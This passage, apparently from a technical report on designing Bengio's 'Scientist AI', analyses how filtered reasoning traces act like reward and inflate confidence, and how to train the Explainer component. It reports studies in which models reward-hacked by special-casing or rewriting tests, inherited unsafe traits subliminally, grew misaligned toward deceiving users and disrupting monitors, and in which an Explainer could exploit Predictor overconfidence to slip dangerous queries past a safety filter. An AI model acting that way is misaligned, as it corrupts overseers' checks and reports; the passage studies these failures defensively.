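| 1 | Random weights, no teacher | A full training run, and contextualizing a whole corpus | Errors from the data, the prior and unfinished training |
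| 2 | Base model with open data and no model-written reasoning or instructions | Few recent models may qualify, and a builder who trains one pays for a full run | Habits of imitating human writers |
| 3 | Base model with open data that includes some reasoning traces | An audit of the data | Traits and overconfidence from the models that wrote the traces |
| 4 | Random weights, distilled from an outcome-trained teacher | The teacher's outputs, plus most of a full training run | The teacher's visible errors and perhaps some of its traits |
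| 5 | Base model distilled from an outcome-trained teacher with the same starting weights | The teacher's outputs and a short training run | The same, with subliminal transfer at its most likely |
| 6 | Outcome-trained checkpoint | A short training run | Anything that later training doesn't reach |

Training from random weights takes far more compute than further training of an existing model. For a network of a given size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so a run on 4.6 trillion tokens, the size of OLMo 2's training data, takes about 460 times as much as further training on 10 billion. Starting from random weights is also technically risky, because Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

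Ranks 3 and 4 are close. A base model trained on a few billion tokens of reasoning traces among trillions of others has probably absorbed less from reasoners than a fresh student whose training targets all came from one. But if the teacher's main fault is suppressed and never appears in its outputs, the evidence from unlearning favours the fresh student. A base model with undisclosed training data belongs below both, because the builder can't tell how much reasoning data it was trained on or whether it shares a lineage with the reasoner used elsewhere in the system.

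## Using synthetic reasoning traces as training data

An outcome-trained reasoner can write worked solutions far faster than people can, so a builder will be tempted to train the Predictor on them. The usual precaution is to discard traces that end in a wrong answer. But even if the builder never runs reinforcement learning on the Predictor, fine-tuning a model on its own correct traces moves its weights in the same direction as a 0/1 reward for correct answers.

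### Filtering as a form of reward

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model writes trace y on question x, and let r be 1 if the trace ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Basic reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

E[r · ∇ log π(y | x)], with y sampled from the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of texts D moves them in the direction

E[∇ log π(y | x)], with y drawn from D.

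*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives both formulas. When the builder makes D by sampling traces from the model and discarding the wrong ones, each discarded trace drops out of the sum, as it would if its term were multiplied by r = 0, and each kept trace has r = 1. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore move the model in the same direction, but their step lengths differ because fine-tuning averages over only the kept traces and reinforcement learning averages over all of them.

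The match is exact only while the traces come from the current weights. Further fine-tuning on the same traces pulls the model towards the distribution of kept traces, and the builder can then sample again and repeat. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists three methods that follow this pattern: STaR (2022), ReST (2023) and ReST-EM (2023). "EM" stands for expectation–maximization, which here means alternating between collecting successful traces and fitting the weights to them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes fine-tuning on correct samples and reinforcement learning in the same form, with answer correctness as the reward.

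If the traces come from a separate teacher, the student learns to imitate the teacher's successful traces rather than following its own reward gradient. The teacher would learn to do the same after one full round of filtering its traces and retraining on them.

A sceptic might reply that all fine-tuning is reinforcement learning in this sense. *GFT* (2026) does derive ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference text exactly. But that formula also multiplies each term by 1/π(y | x), and this weight makes the difference. Suppose "yes" is correct 60 per cent of the time and the model says "yes" with probability p. With the weight, the slope with respect to the model's raw score is

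0.6(1 − p) − 0.4p = 0.6 − p,

which is the slope of the log score and is zero at 0.6. Filtering the model's own samples omits the weight, so the slope becomes

0.6p(1 − p) − 0.4(1 − p)p = 0.2p(1 − p).

This is the slope of the 0/1 reward from earlier, and it pushes p towards 1.

### How 0.6 becomes certainty

Suppose there are 100 questions where the evidence gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, so A is correct on 60 of them. A well-calibrated teacher that can't tell the questions apart answers A 60 times and B 40 times. Its A answers are right 60 per cent of the time and its B answers 40 per cent.

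| | Answer A | Answer B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Traces kept after filtering | 36 | 16 | 36/52 = 0.69 |

A student that copies the kept traces answers A 69 per cent of the time. Each time the builder samples from the student on new questions of the same kind, filters the traces and retrains, the odds of A rise by another factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The student answers A 77 per cent of the time after the second round, 84 per cent after the third and 99 per cent after the tenth, approaching 100 per cent with further rounds. The student becomes more confident than the evidence justifies, even though every trace the builder kept was correct.

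In general, filtering multiplies the model's probability for each answer by the chance that the answer is correct, then rescales. If the teacher starts out calibrated, one round therefore squares the odds, and k rounds raise them to the power k + 1. Three rounds have the same effect as the sharpened sampling described earlier with α = 4, which also turned 0.6 into 0.84. Small probabilities shrink by a larger factor, so a 3 per cent chance of harm falls to about 0.1 per cent after one round. Training on labels from a model's own majority vote can shift probabilities in the same direction, even without an answer key.

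A builder can avoid this distortion by keeping the same number of correct traces for every question. If the teacher tries each question until it succeeds, the 100 kept traces contain 60 for A and 40 for B. Fine-tuning on a question then follows the gradient of the log score, ∇ log P(correct | x), where P(correct | x) is the total probability of all traces that end in the right answer. The optimum is therefore 0.6 again.

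Even with this repair, questions that the teacher never answers correctly drop out of the data. The text of the traces can also mislead, because a trace that reached B by luck serves as an example of a good argument for B, and nothing shows that the same argument fails 60 per cent of the time.

### What traces carry besides answers

Training on honest, correct solutions can still teach a model to cheat if the accompanying reasoning favours cheating. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the incorrect one, which they counted as a hack. With a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, the model hacked 28 per cent of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per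 problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and partly by hand, which left 146 traces.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these traces without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than the baseline, even though every solution in its training data was honest. When they kept the system prompt during training, the hacking rate fell.

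The likely cause is the reasoning before the code. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20 per cent contained a remark that one was wrong. The training data didn't include the prompt, so nothing in it explained this focus on tests, and the model presumably learned the focus as its own way of approaching a problem. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the code alone, so the experiment doesn't confirm this cause.

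The same traces increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The effect therefore probably does not depend entirely on a shared starting point, whereas subliminal learning mostly does. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues doubt that this mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models.

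Filtering out training data that shows visible signs of a trait may not stop a student model from acquiring it either. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of a biased teacher's output, and the student still acquired the trait.

The check can also fail. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. They collected 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 per cent of those were cheats. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter accepted these traces as successes.

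Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the kept traces and then trained them with a reward for passing the tests. Only two of eight models learned to cheat under this reward without the fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate rose from almost zero to 96 per cent with it. The model cheated by disabling the test, as the teacher sometimes had, whereas a smaller model that learned to cheat from reward alone changed the target number. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the fine-tuning.

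In a further test, they kept the dataset at 2,000 traces and varied the share that contained cheating. All three small models tested were slower to cheat when that share was 5 per cent than when it was 10 or 20 per cent.

A Predictor would never go through the later reward training, so the tendency might stay dormant. It would also be hard to notice, because the fine-tuned models almost never cheated before that training began. The relearning test from the previous section suits this case better than checking ordinary behaviour.

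*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if the checker is the only source of information about correctness, training logs cannot show which accepted answers were hacks, even if they record the model's probabilities and gradients along with the prompts, responses and verdicts. Identifying the hacks requires independent evidence, which the builder could easily get in the puzzle by evaluating the model's expression against the original numbers, outside any file the model can edit.

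Learning to cheat can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with rewards on 103 coding problems that had incorrect tests. In runs where the model learned to hack, it also became more misaligned on a combined score that covered deceiving users, disrupting a monitoring system and framing a colleague. Misalignment did not increase in runs that used a patched version of the environment.

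That result came from reward rather than imitation, and the difference seems to matter. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites work by Jørgenvåg and others in which reinforcement learning produced stronger misalignment than fine-tuning on matched samples. Imitating traces may therefore cause less misalignment than training with reward. None of these experiments measured a Predictor's probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about one.

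### Recording traces as claims

The alternative to filtering is to treat a trace as evidence about the model that wrote it. Contextualization already treats human sources this way, and *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) called an earlier version of the method "truthified data". A trace would be rewritten as "model M, trained on reward R, wrote X in reply to prompt T", and only its verified steps would enter the training data as facts.

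| Material | Form | Example of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Step accepted by a proof checker | Fact | "Lemma L follows from axioms S" |
| Program output reproduced by the builder | Fact | "Program P returned 17 on input I" |
| Final answer | Claim | "Model M, trained on reward R, answered A to question Q under prompt T" |
| Unchecked step | Claim | "Model M wrote that the series converges" |
| Wrong answer or abandoned attempt | Claim | "Model M answered B to question Q", with the true answer as a separate record if someone has measured or proved it |

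The record should include the prompt that produced each trace. Azarbal and colleagues found that the same honest traces raised or lowered the rate of hacking depending on whether the training data included that prompt. Chat fine-tuning differs from the Predictor's training, but in both cases leaving out the prompt would hide part of the reason the text was written.

The training data should include the wrong answers too, because relabelling alone doesn't correct the bias created by filtering them out. In the example with 100 questions, M answers A on 36 of the 60 questions where A is true and on 24 of the 40 where B is true. Both rates are 60 per cent, so M's answer carries no information about the truth, and a good Predictor should keep the probability of A at 0.6 whatever M answers. If the builder keeps only the correct traces, 52 records remain, and M is right in all of them. A Predictor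 trained on those records would learn that M is always right. The next time M answered B, the Predictor would raise the probability of B from 0.4 to nearly 1, even though every record it had learned from was true and correctly labelled.

The Predictor can in principle allow for a filter it knows about, because the formalism of Bengio and colleagues has a variable for which statement the data collection selected at each point. But knowing the selection rule doesn't restore the discarded information. The 36 to 16 split could come from the teacher in the example, or from one that answers A 69 per cent of the time on questions that are really coin tosses, and the Predictor can't tell which from the kept traces. If storage is a problem, the builder can keep a random sample of all traces, or at least record how many the filter removed for each question and answer.

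Keeping failures in their natural proportion preserves the teacher's frequencies, which helps only if those frequencies were right. Suppose that on one kind of question the teacher answers A 80 per cent of the time and B the rest. A student that imitates every trace will do the same. If A is correct on 60 per cent of these questions, according to recorded outcomes, the builder can restore the right mix by weighting A traces by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and B traces by 0.4/0.2 = 2. These weights depend on the evidence about that kind of question, so a trace gets the same weight whether or not it succeeded. For the Predictor itself, it is simpler to learn the probability of A from recorded outcomes with the log score and to use the traces only as records of what M wrote.

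Verified facts also need care. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, "the test file returned True" accurately reported a program run, but the model had rewritten the file. A factual record of a run should therefore identify the exact code and input. A claim that the program solved the problem needs to be checked separately against the original problem.

Selection can distort verified material too. If the dataset includes every conjecture that M proved and none that it failed to prove or that turned out false, each record is true, but the Predictor may learn to predict that most conjectures of that kind are true.

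### An unfinished part of the design

All of this depends on a contextualizer, but nobody has publicly shown that one works, and the 2026 design lacks a finished algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors, such as a claim being mistaken for a fact, and propose handling them with data-quality checks and more abstention. They also concede that the design does not rule out attacks on the contextualizer.

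Machine-written text makes the job harder. The definition requires a claim's source, venue and time, but not the reward used to train the source. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their rewards in full, and much model-written text on the web is unlabeled. If the author is known to be a model, a builder can write "trained on an unknown reward". Otherwise, the builder must record the text as if any kind of author might have written it.

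A single model can also produce more records than any human source, and those records are not independent. Suppose one trace in favour of a claim should multiply the claim's odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, ten independent sources of that quality would raise the odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. Ten traces from one model may all repeat the same mistake, and would then justify little more than the 60 per cent that a single trace does. The Predictor has to learn that the traces agree because they share a source.

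Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to become the Predictor's main explanation of what people write, because the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs. For this reason, they require the Explainer to propose "X is true" as an explanation whenever a source claims X. This argument is weaker for an outcome-trained model, because its statements also depend on what its grader accepted. "The grader rewards X" may therefore explain them as well as "X is true" does. The two explanations agree wherever the grader was right, so the Predictor needs records of cases where the grader was wrong to tell them apart. Filtering the traces by that grader's verdicts leaves its errors in the data without marking them as errors.

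It is also unclear how deeply a label affects what a network learns. Jose and Stastny tested a loosely similar idea. Before reward training, they fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view, even when challenged, but reward training still made it misaligned. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. A short prompt with a similar message, given during reward training, prevented the increase.

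The documents worked better when they introduced a new association. After training on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack also began to judge ethical questions by consequences. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create links more easily than they can override existing ones. If that holds for contextualization, it favours training a Predictor on contextualized records from the start over adding them to a model that has already read the same claims as plain text. This inference is tentative because their experiment used one model and one environment, and their documents contained arguments for an opinion instead of source labels.

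Bengio and colleagues suggest tests for a concrete implementation but report no results from them. An evaluator could ask the Predictor about "X" and "S claimed X" in pairs and check that the answers differ when they should. The evaluator could also check whether the answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether the Predictor handles contradictions correctly.

For machine-written traces, a builder could add a test based on the 0.6 example. The builder generates questions whose posterior is known to be 0.6, then trains three small Predictors on the same outcome records: one without traces, one with all of a teacher's traces, and one with only the correct traces. Each should give 0.6 when the query leaves out the teacher's answer. A figure near 0.69 from the third would suggest that it had learned the frequencies in the filtered traces. When the query includes the teacher's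 answer, the first two should still give about 0.6, while the third may jump towards that answer. Until a contextualizer passes tests of this kind, the cautious choice is to admit only the verified steps from the traces.

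## Training the component that proposes explanations

A builder can exclude an outside reasoner's traces, but the Explainer's statements still reach the Predictor throughout training. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth, and they don't specify a loss for training it. Their closest advice is to reward a learned tool selector for improving the objective J.

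The builder therefore has to choose the loss, and a poor choice can distort the Predictor's answers even if the Predictor trains only on a proper scoring rule.

### When sampling frequencies stand in for probabilities

Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and the question is whether the deaths will stop after the first cold week. There are three possible causes:

| Cause | Posterior | Chance that the deaths stop | How often the proposer samples it | Importance weight |
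|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Parasite | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 3.75 |
| Chemical spill | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |

The right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the system samples causes from this proposer and averages the predictions, it gets 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.84. Each prediction is correct given its cause, but the proposer suggests low oxygen too often.

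Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each sample by its posterior probability divided by the proposer's probability of sampling it. The weighted average is 0.59 again, but the estimate is noisier because a few samples get large weights. The builder usually knows the posterior only up to a constant, and so divides by the sum of the weights. With 100 samples, the typical error of that estimate is about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for samples drawn from the posterior. Reducing the error to 0.03 takes about five times as many samples.

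Weights also can't correct for a cause that is missing from the samples. Ten samples are all low oxygen about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the normalized estimate is then 0.9.

The 2026 design avoids part of this problem because the Predictor supplies the probability of each statement. If the Explainer proposes "low oxygen is the cause", the Predictor should assign that statement a probability of 0.5. It should also assign a probability of 0.9 to the deaths stopping if the statement is true, and 0.28 if it is false. The overall probability that the deaths stop is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.59, and any other statement would lead to the same number. This holds only if the Predictor's probabilities are all consistent with one another. A real network's probabilities won't be, so different statements will lead to different answers, and the Explainer's training will influence which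 answer comes out.

### When a reward acts like evidence

For a reward r and a model π that starts from π₀, training with the Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best possible π has a simple form,

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for π\* turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π\*.

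*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that training minimizes the divergence from the updated distribution π\*, which is different from the divergence in the penalty.

The result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior if π₀ is the prior over hypotheses, the reward is the log-probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, and β = 1, because exp(r) is then the likelihood. If the deaths in the lake stop, the probabilities of the three causes move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.76, 0.20 and 0.03. At β = 0.5 the likelihood is squared, as if the builder had seen the same thing happen in two independent cases, and the probability of low oxygen rises to 0.89. At β = 2 the evidence gets half the weight it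 should.

A 0/1 reward also produces an update, but the evidence is "the grader accepted this", and the builder sets its strength by choosing the penalty weight β. The update multiplies the odds of each accepted answer relative to each rejected one by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the observation as close to absolute truth.

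Such a reward could easily have produced the proposer in the table. Suppose the system samples one cause, draws "yes" or "no" with the Predictor's probability given that cause, and earns 1 if the answer matches what happened. The deaths stop 59 per cent of the time, so low oxygen earns 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.572 on average, the parasite 0.482 and the spill 0.428. If training starts from the correct posterior with β = 0.05, the proposer ends up giving the three causes probabilities of 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02, which raises the forecast from the correct 0.59 to 0.84.

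Two further conditions are hard to meet with language models. First, the starting model's probabilities must match a prior over hypotheses, but they apply to wordings and need not match anyone's prior. Second, training must have converged for the formula to apply, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early at a set distance from the starting model. A model described as "KL-regularized" in a training report therefore doesn't necessarily sample from a posterior.

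### Four candidate losses

The lake example separates the main candidates. Here the proposer doesn't see the outcome, and nothing ties it to its starting point.

| What the builder rewards | What the proposer settles on | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A correct yes-or-no answer | Always low oxygen | 0.90 |
| Log-likelihood of the outcome, for each sample alone | Always the parasite | 0.40 |
| Log-likelihood of the outcome, for the average over many samples | Any mixture that averages to 0.59 | 0.59 |
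| A match to the Predictor's posterior | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.59 |

The second row's result is surprising because the log score is proper, but it follows from each sampled cause having to serve as a whole forecast. The parasite's 0.4 has the highest expected log score, −0.75, compared with −1.01 for low oxygen and −1.40 for the spill. Subtracting the Predictor's own log score, so that the reward becomes a gain in log-likelihood, doesn't change the ranking.

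Scoring the average forecast determines that average but not how often the proposer picks each explanation. A proposer that picks low oxygen 38 per cent of the time, the parasite 62 per cent and the spill never also reaches 0.59. Because it never picks the spill, it would badly misjudge whether divers will find solvent in the sediment.

If the Explainer does see the outcome, a reward for log-likelihood alone is trivial to satisfy: "the deaths stopped" explains perfectly why the deaths stopped. The variational bound charges for this. For an outcome y and any distribution q over hypotheses h,

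log P(y) ≥ E[log P(y | h)] − KL(q ‖ P(h)),

with the expectation taken under q, and the two sides are equal when q is the posterior P(h | y). The right-hand side is the KL-penalized reward with a log-likelihood reward and β = 1. Restating the outcome now scores 0 for likelihood but pays ln(1/0.59) = 0.53 for assuming something that had only a 0.59 chance beforehand. The total is log P(y), the same as for the honest posterior, so the trick gains nothing.

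Omitting an explanation lowers the bound fairly little, though. If the deaths stopped and the proposer only ever mentions low oxygen, the bound is −0.80, compared with −0.53 at the optimum. A sampler that can't represent every hypothesis will tend to omit the minor ones, which may be the ones that matter for a safety query.

A builder also has to separate explaining from forecasting. Once the deaths have stopped, 0.76, 0.20 and 0.03 are the right frequencies for explaining why. Using them to forecast whether deaths will stop at another lake would give a probability of 0.77, because they are based on the deaths having stopped, which hasn't happened there.

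### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are meant to sample from the whole posterior. They learn to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward, whereas an ordinary reward-trained model learns to produce the outputs with the highest reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to chains of reasoning. Bengio co-wrote it, and the 2026 paper cites it when introducing the Explainer but doesn't adopt its loss.

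Let X be a question, Y its answer and Z the reasoning between them. The reward for Z is the probability that a language model assigns to the text XZY. For a fixed X and Y, this probability is proportional to P(Z | X, Y), the posterior over explanations, so training doesn't require summing over all possible explanations.

The loss compares pairs of points where a text could end. If ending after step i has reward 2 and ending after the later step j has reward 1, the sampler should end at i twice as often as it continues to j and ends there. For each pair, the loss takes the logarithm of the factor by which the sampler's ratio differs from the right one and squares it, then adds up the results over all pairs. The loss can reach zero for every text at once, so in principle the training texts may come from any source that gives every text some chance of appearing. Hu and colleagues used a mix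 of the sampler's current output, output sampled at another temperature, and texts stored from earlier in training.

This suggests that an outcome-trained reasoner could be used only to supply candidate explanations. The loss would train the sampler to produce each one as often as the Predictor's probabilities imply, not to imitate the reasoner. With finite training, the sampler may still neglect explanations that the reasoner never suggests.

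A small experiment shows how the two kinds of training differ. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for random integers from 0 to 100, and it produced some far more often than others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because all valid numbers earn the same reward. GFlowNet training made the distribution nearly uniform, reducing its divergence from uniform to about 0.0001, down from 3.37.

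They then trained the same model to solve sums step by step with a calculator that could only handle two numbers at a time. The training set had 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions, all with three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
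| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found solutions that earned high rewards but weren't valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which did not distinguish good reasoning from bad. This is a direct example of a proposer exploiting errors in its reward model. The GFlowNet used the same flawed reward model and did much better, which they attribute to its covering the whole distribution instead of one peak. PPO did worse than a simple prompt, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap, and one arithmetic task with a 2021 model is limited evidence about other settings.

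Another experiment trained the judge on the sampled explanations. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was subjective. With ten labelled examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached 64.3 per cent accuracy and the GFlowNet reached 71.4. Training the judge on the GFlowNet's explanations then raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, but with twenty examples the same step lowered it from 81.1 to 78.7. The step resembles what the Explainer's statements do to the Predictor. It is statistically valid as long as the samples follow the posterior; otherwise, the judge learns from a biased selection.

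Hu and colleagues say their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so any miscalibration in the model remains. If the Predictor gives the chemical spill a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, a perfect GFlowNet will propose it 2 per cent of the time. A GFlowNet will also match a bad target. For sentence continuations, Hu and colleagues trained theirs towards a deliberately sharpened distribution, similar to the one that turned 0.6 into 0.84 earlier.

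### Rewards that include a proper score

A builder who prefers ordinary reinforcement learning can put the proper score into the reward. Damani and colleagues had their model state an answer and a confidence q, and paid

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual correctness reward and the second is the Brier loss.

It isn't obvious that these two terms can coexist. The model could choose an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and have a perfect Brier loss. Their theorem rules this out. If an answer is right with probability p, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

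p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model scores highest by giving its most probable answer and stating its actual confidence. For the compounds in the opening example, "yes" at 0.6 scores 0.36 and "no" at 0.4 scores 0.16.

The log score would break the theorem. With an honest confidence, the expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.07 at p = 0.6. A deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is better, and the same is true whenever the best available answer is less than about 65 per cent likely to be right. A larger bonus λ for correct answers shrinks the problem without removing it. For a loss S(q, c), the condition is

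S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

With the Brier loss, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. With the log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had the same loophole.

They compared their reward with two alternatives. The first rewards only correctness. The second does the same but also trains a separate classifier with log loss to predict whether the answers are right. "Elsewhere" means datasets outside the training domain.

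| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
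| Mathematics | Correctness, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Correctness plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy on the training domains and greatly improved calibration. The improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the ordinary reward-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

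The separate classifier is the closest these experiments come to the split between Explainer and Predictor, since one model proposes and another, trained with a proper scoring rule, judges. It recovered most of the benefit. The classifier started from the base model, so its weights hadn't gone through the correctness training, but it did learn from the reward-trained model's outputs.

A calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, and outside the training domain the model could be confident in several contradictory answers at once. A variant that first imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 had a lower calibration error outside that domain (0.18), but its accuracy there fell to 43.8 per cent. For a Scientist AI, this imitation step would also bring in text from an outcome-trained reasoner.

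The update rule affects calibration as well as the reward does, since GRPO's rescaling within groups can itself cause overconfidence. Damani and colleagues removed part of that rescaling, the division by each group's standard deviation, so a builder who copies only their reward formula may not get their results. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, both from 2026, explore further training methods for keeping reasoning models calibrated.

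This reward limits the Explainer in a way that better calibration wouldn't fix, because the optimal output is still a single best answer, now with a calibrated probability. In the lake example, a model trained this way would name low oxygen every time and assign it a probability of 0.5. That would make it a reasonable adviser, but the Explainer is supposed to propose the parasite and the spill as well.

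### The leak through the choice of statements

The log score above had a problem because the model could choose what it was scored on. The Explainer can similarly influence the Predictor by choosing which statements it learns from. Blocking gradients between the two networks doesn't prevent this, since the influence passes through the training data.

If the builder rewards the Explainer when the Predictor's loss is low, the Explainer will learn to pick easy statements, because the expected Brier loss is 0.01 for a statement with probability 0.99 and 0.24 for one with probability 0.6. If the builder rewards high loss, the Explainer will pick coin tosses, from which the Predictor can learn nothing. It is better to reward the Explainer for reducing the Predictor's loss on a fixed set of held-out records, provided that the builder also penalizes it for any increase. Otherwise the Explainer could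 gain reward by making the Predictor worse and then repairing the damage.

More seriously, the Explainer could learn to find statements on which the Predictor is overconfident. Suppose the Predictor assigns probability 0.95 to "a factory released warm water into the lake", but the correct posterior is 0.3. The deaths stop with probability 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.457 if it is false, which again averages to 0.59 at the correct posterior. When the Predictor reasons through this statement, it arrives at 0.88. If the Explainer instead chose a statement to which the Predictor assigns the correct probability, the answer would be 0.59.

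| Reward for the Explainer | Accurate statement | Overconfident statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 for a sampled answer, outcome hidden | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Log score, outcome hidden | −0.68 | −0.94 |
| Log score, Explainer knows the deaths stopped | −0.53 | −0.13 |

The 0/1 reward favours the overconfident statement even though the Explainer doesn't know the outcome. The log score favours the accurate statement, but only if the outcome is hidden from the Explainer. An Explainer that can see the outcome will cite the factory as the explanation for lakes where the deaths stopped and something else for the rest.

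That choice changes what the Predictor learns. If the builder attaches the factory statement to all such lakes in the training data, the average slope of the log score with respect to the raw score behind the 0.95 is −0.056, so training lowers the 0.95. If the builder attaches the statement only to lakes where the deaths stopped, the slope is +0.024, so training raises it. The records are true and the log score is proper in both cases.

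A sensible rule is therefore to fix the statements before the Explainer sees the outcome, and to let the outcome affect only the probabilities the Predictor assigns to them. The 2026 design can't follow this rule everywhere, because the Explainer must propose "X is true" when a source has claimed X but doesn't have to when the source is silent. A builder could add comparison cases in which a source had the chance to claim X and didn't, though Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this.

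With unlimited capacity and training, the choice of statements would matter much less, because the posterior is the optimum for every query that gets any weight. A finite network can't fit every query exactly, so the weight each query gets in training affects where the errors fall. For example, a Predictor might be unable to distinguish two kinds of harm query and give one number for both, when the posterior is 3 per cent for the first kind and 0.1 per cent for the second. With equal weights, the best single answer is 1.55 per cent, and a Scaffold with a 1 per cent limit blocks both. If the Explainer puts 95 per cent of the training weight on the second kind, the best answer falls to 0.245 per cent, and the Scaffold lets the dangerous first kind through.

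The guaranteed share for safety-relevant queries reduces this risk, but as the example shows, it has to be large enough and cover each kind of harm separately. An Explainer rewarded for results in the world could also skew the training queries towards statements that help produce those results. A query and its shuffled counterpart would then no longer have equal weight, and the Predictor's objective would fail the invariance test even though every individual loss is proper.

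Bengio and colleagues concede that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. They guarantee that such queries become rare among those that arrive in deployment. This guarantee barely applies to an Explainer that searches for such queries, since a search can find a one-in-a-million query every time.

The best-supported choice is to train the Explainer to sample in proportion to the Predictor's own probabilities, including the prior, and to have a simple rule with no learned component choose a fixed share of the training statements. The builder can then compare the Predictor's calibration on the Explainer's choices with its calibration on the rule's choices, using statements of similar difficulty and recorded outcomes that neither the Predictor nor the Explainer has seen. If the Predictor is consistently more overconfident on the Explainer's choices,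 the Explainer has probably learned to exploit the Predictor's errors, and the builder should stop training on those choices until the cause is known.

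## Frozen backbones and stop-gradient boundaries

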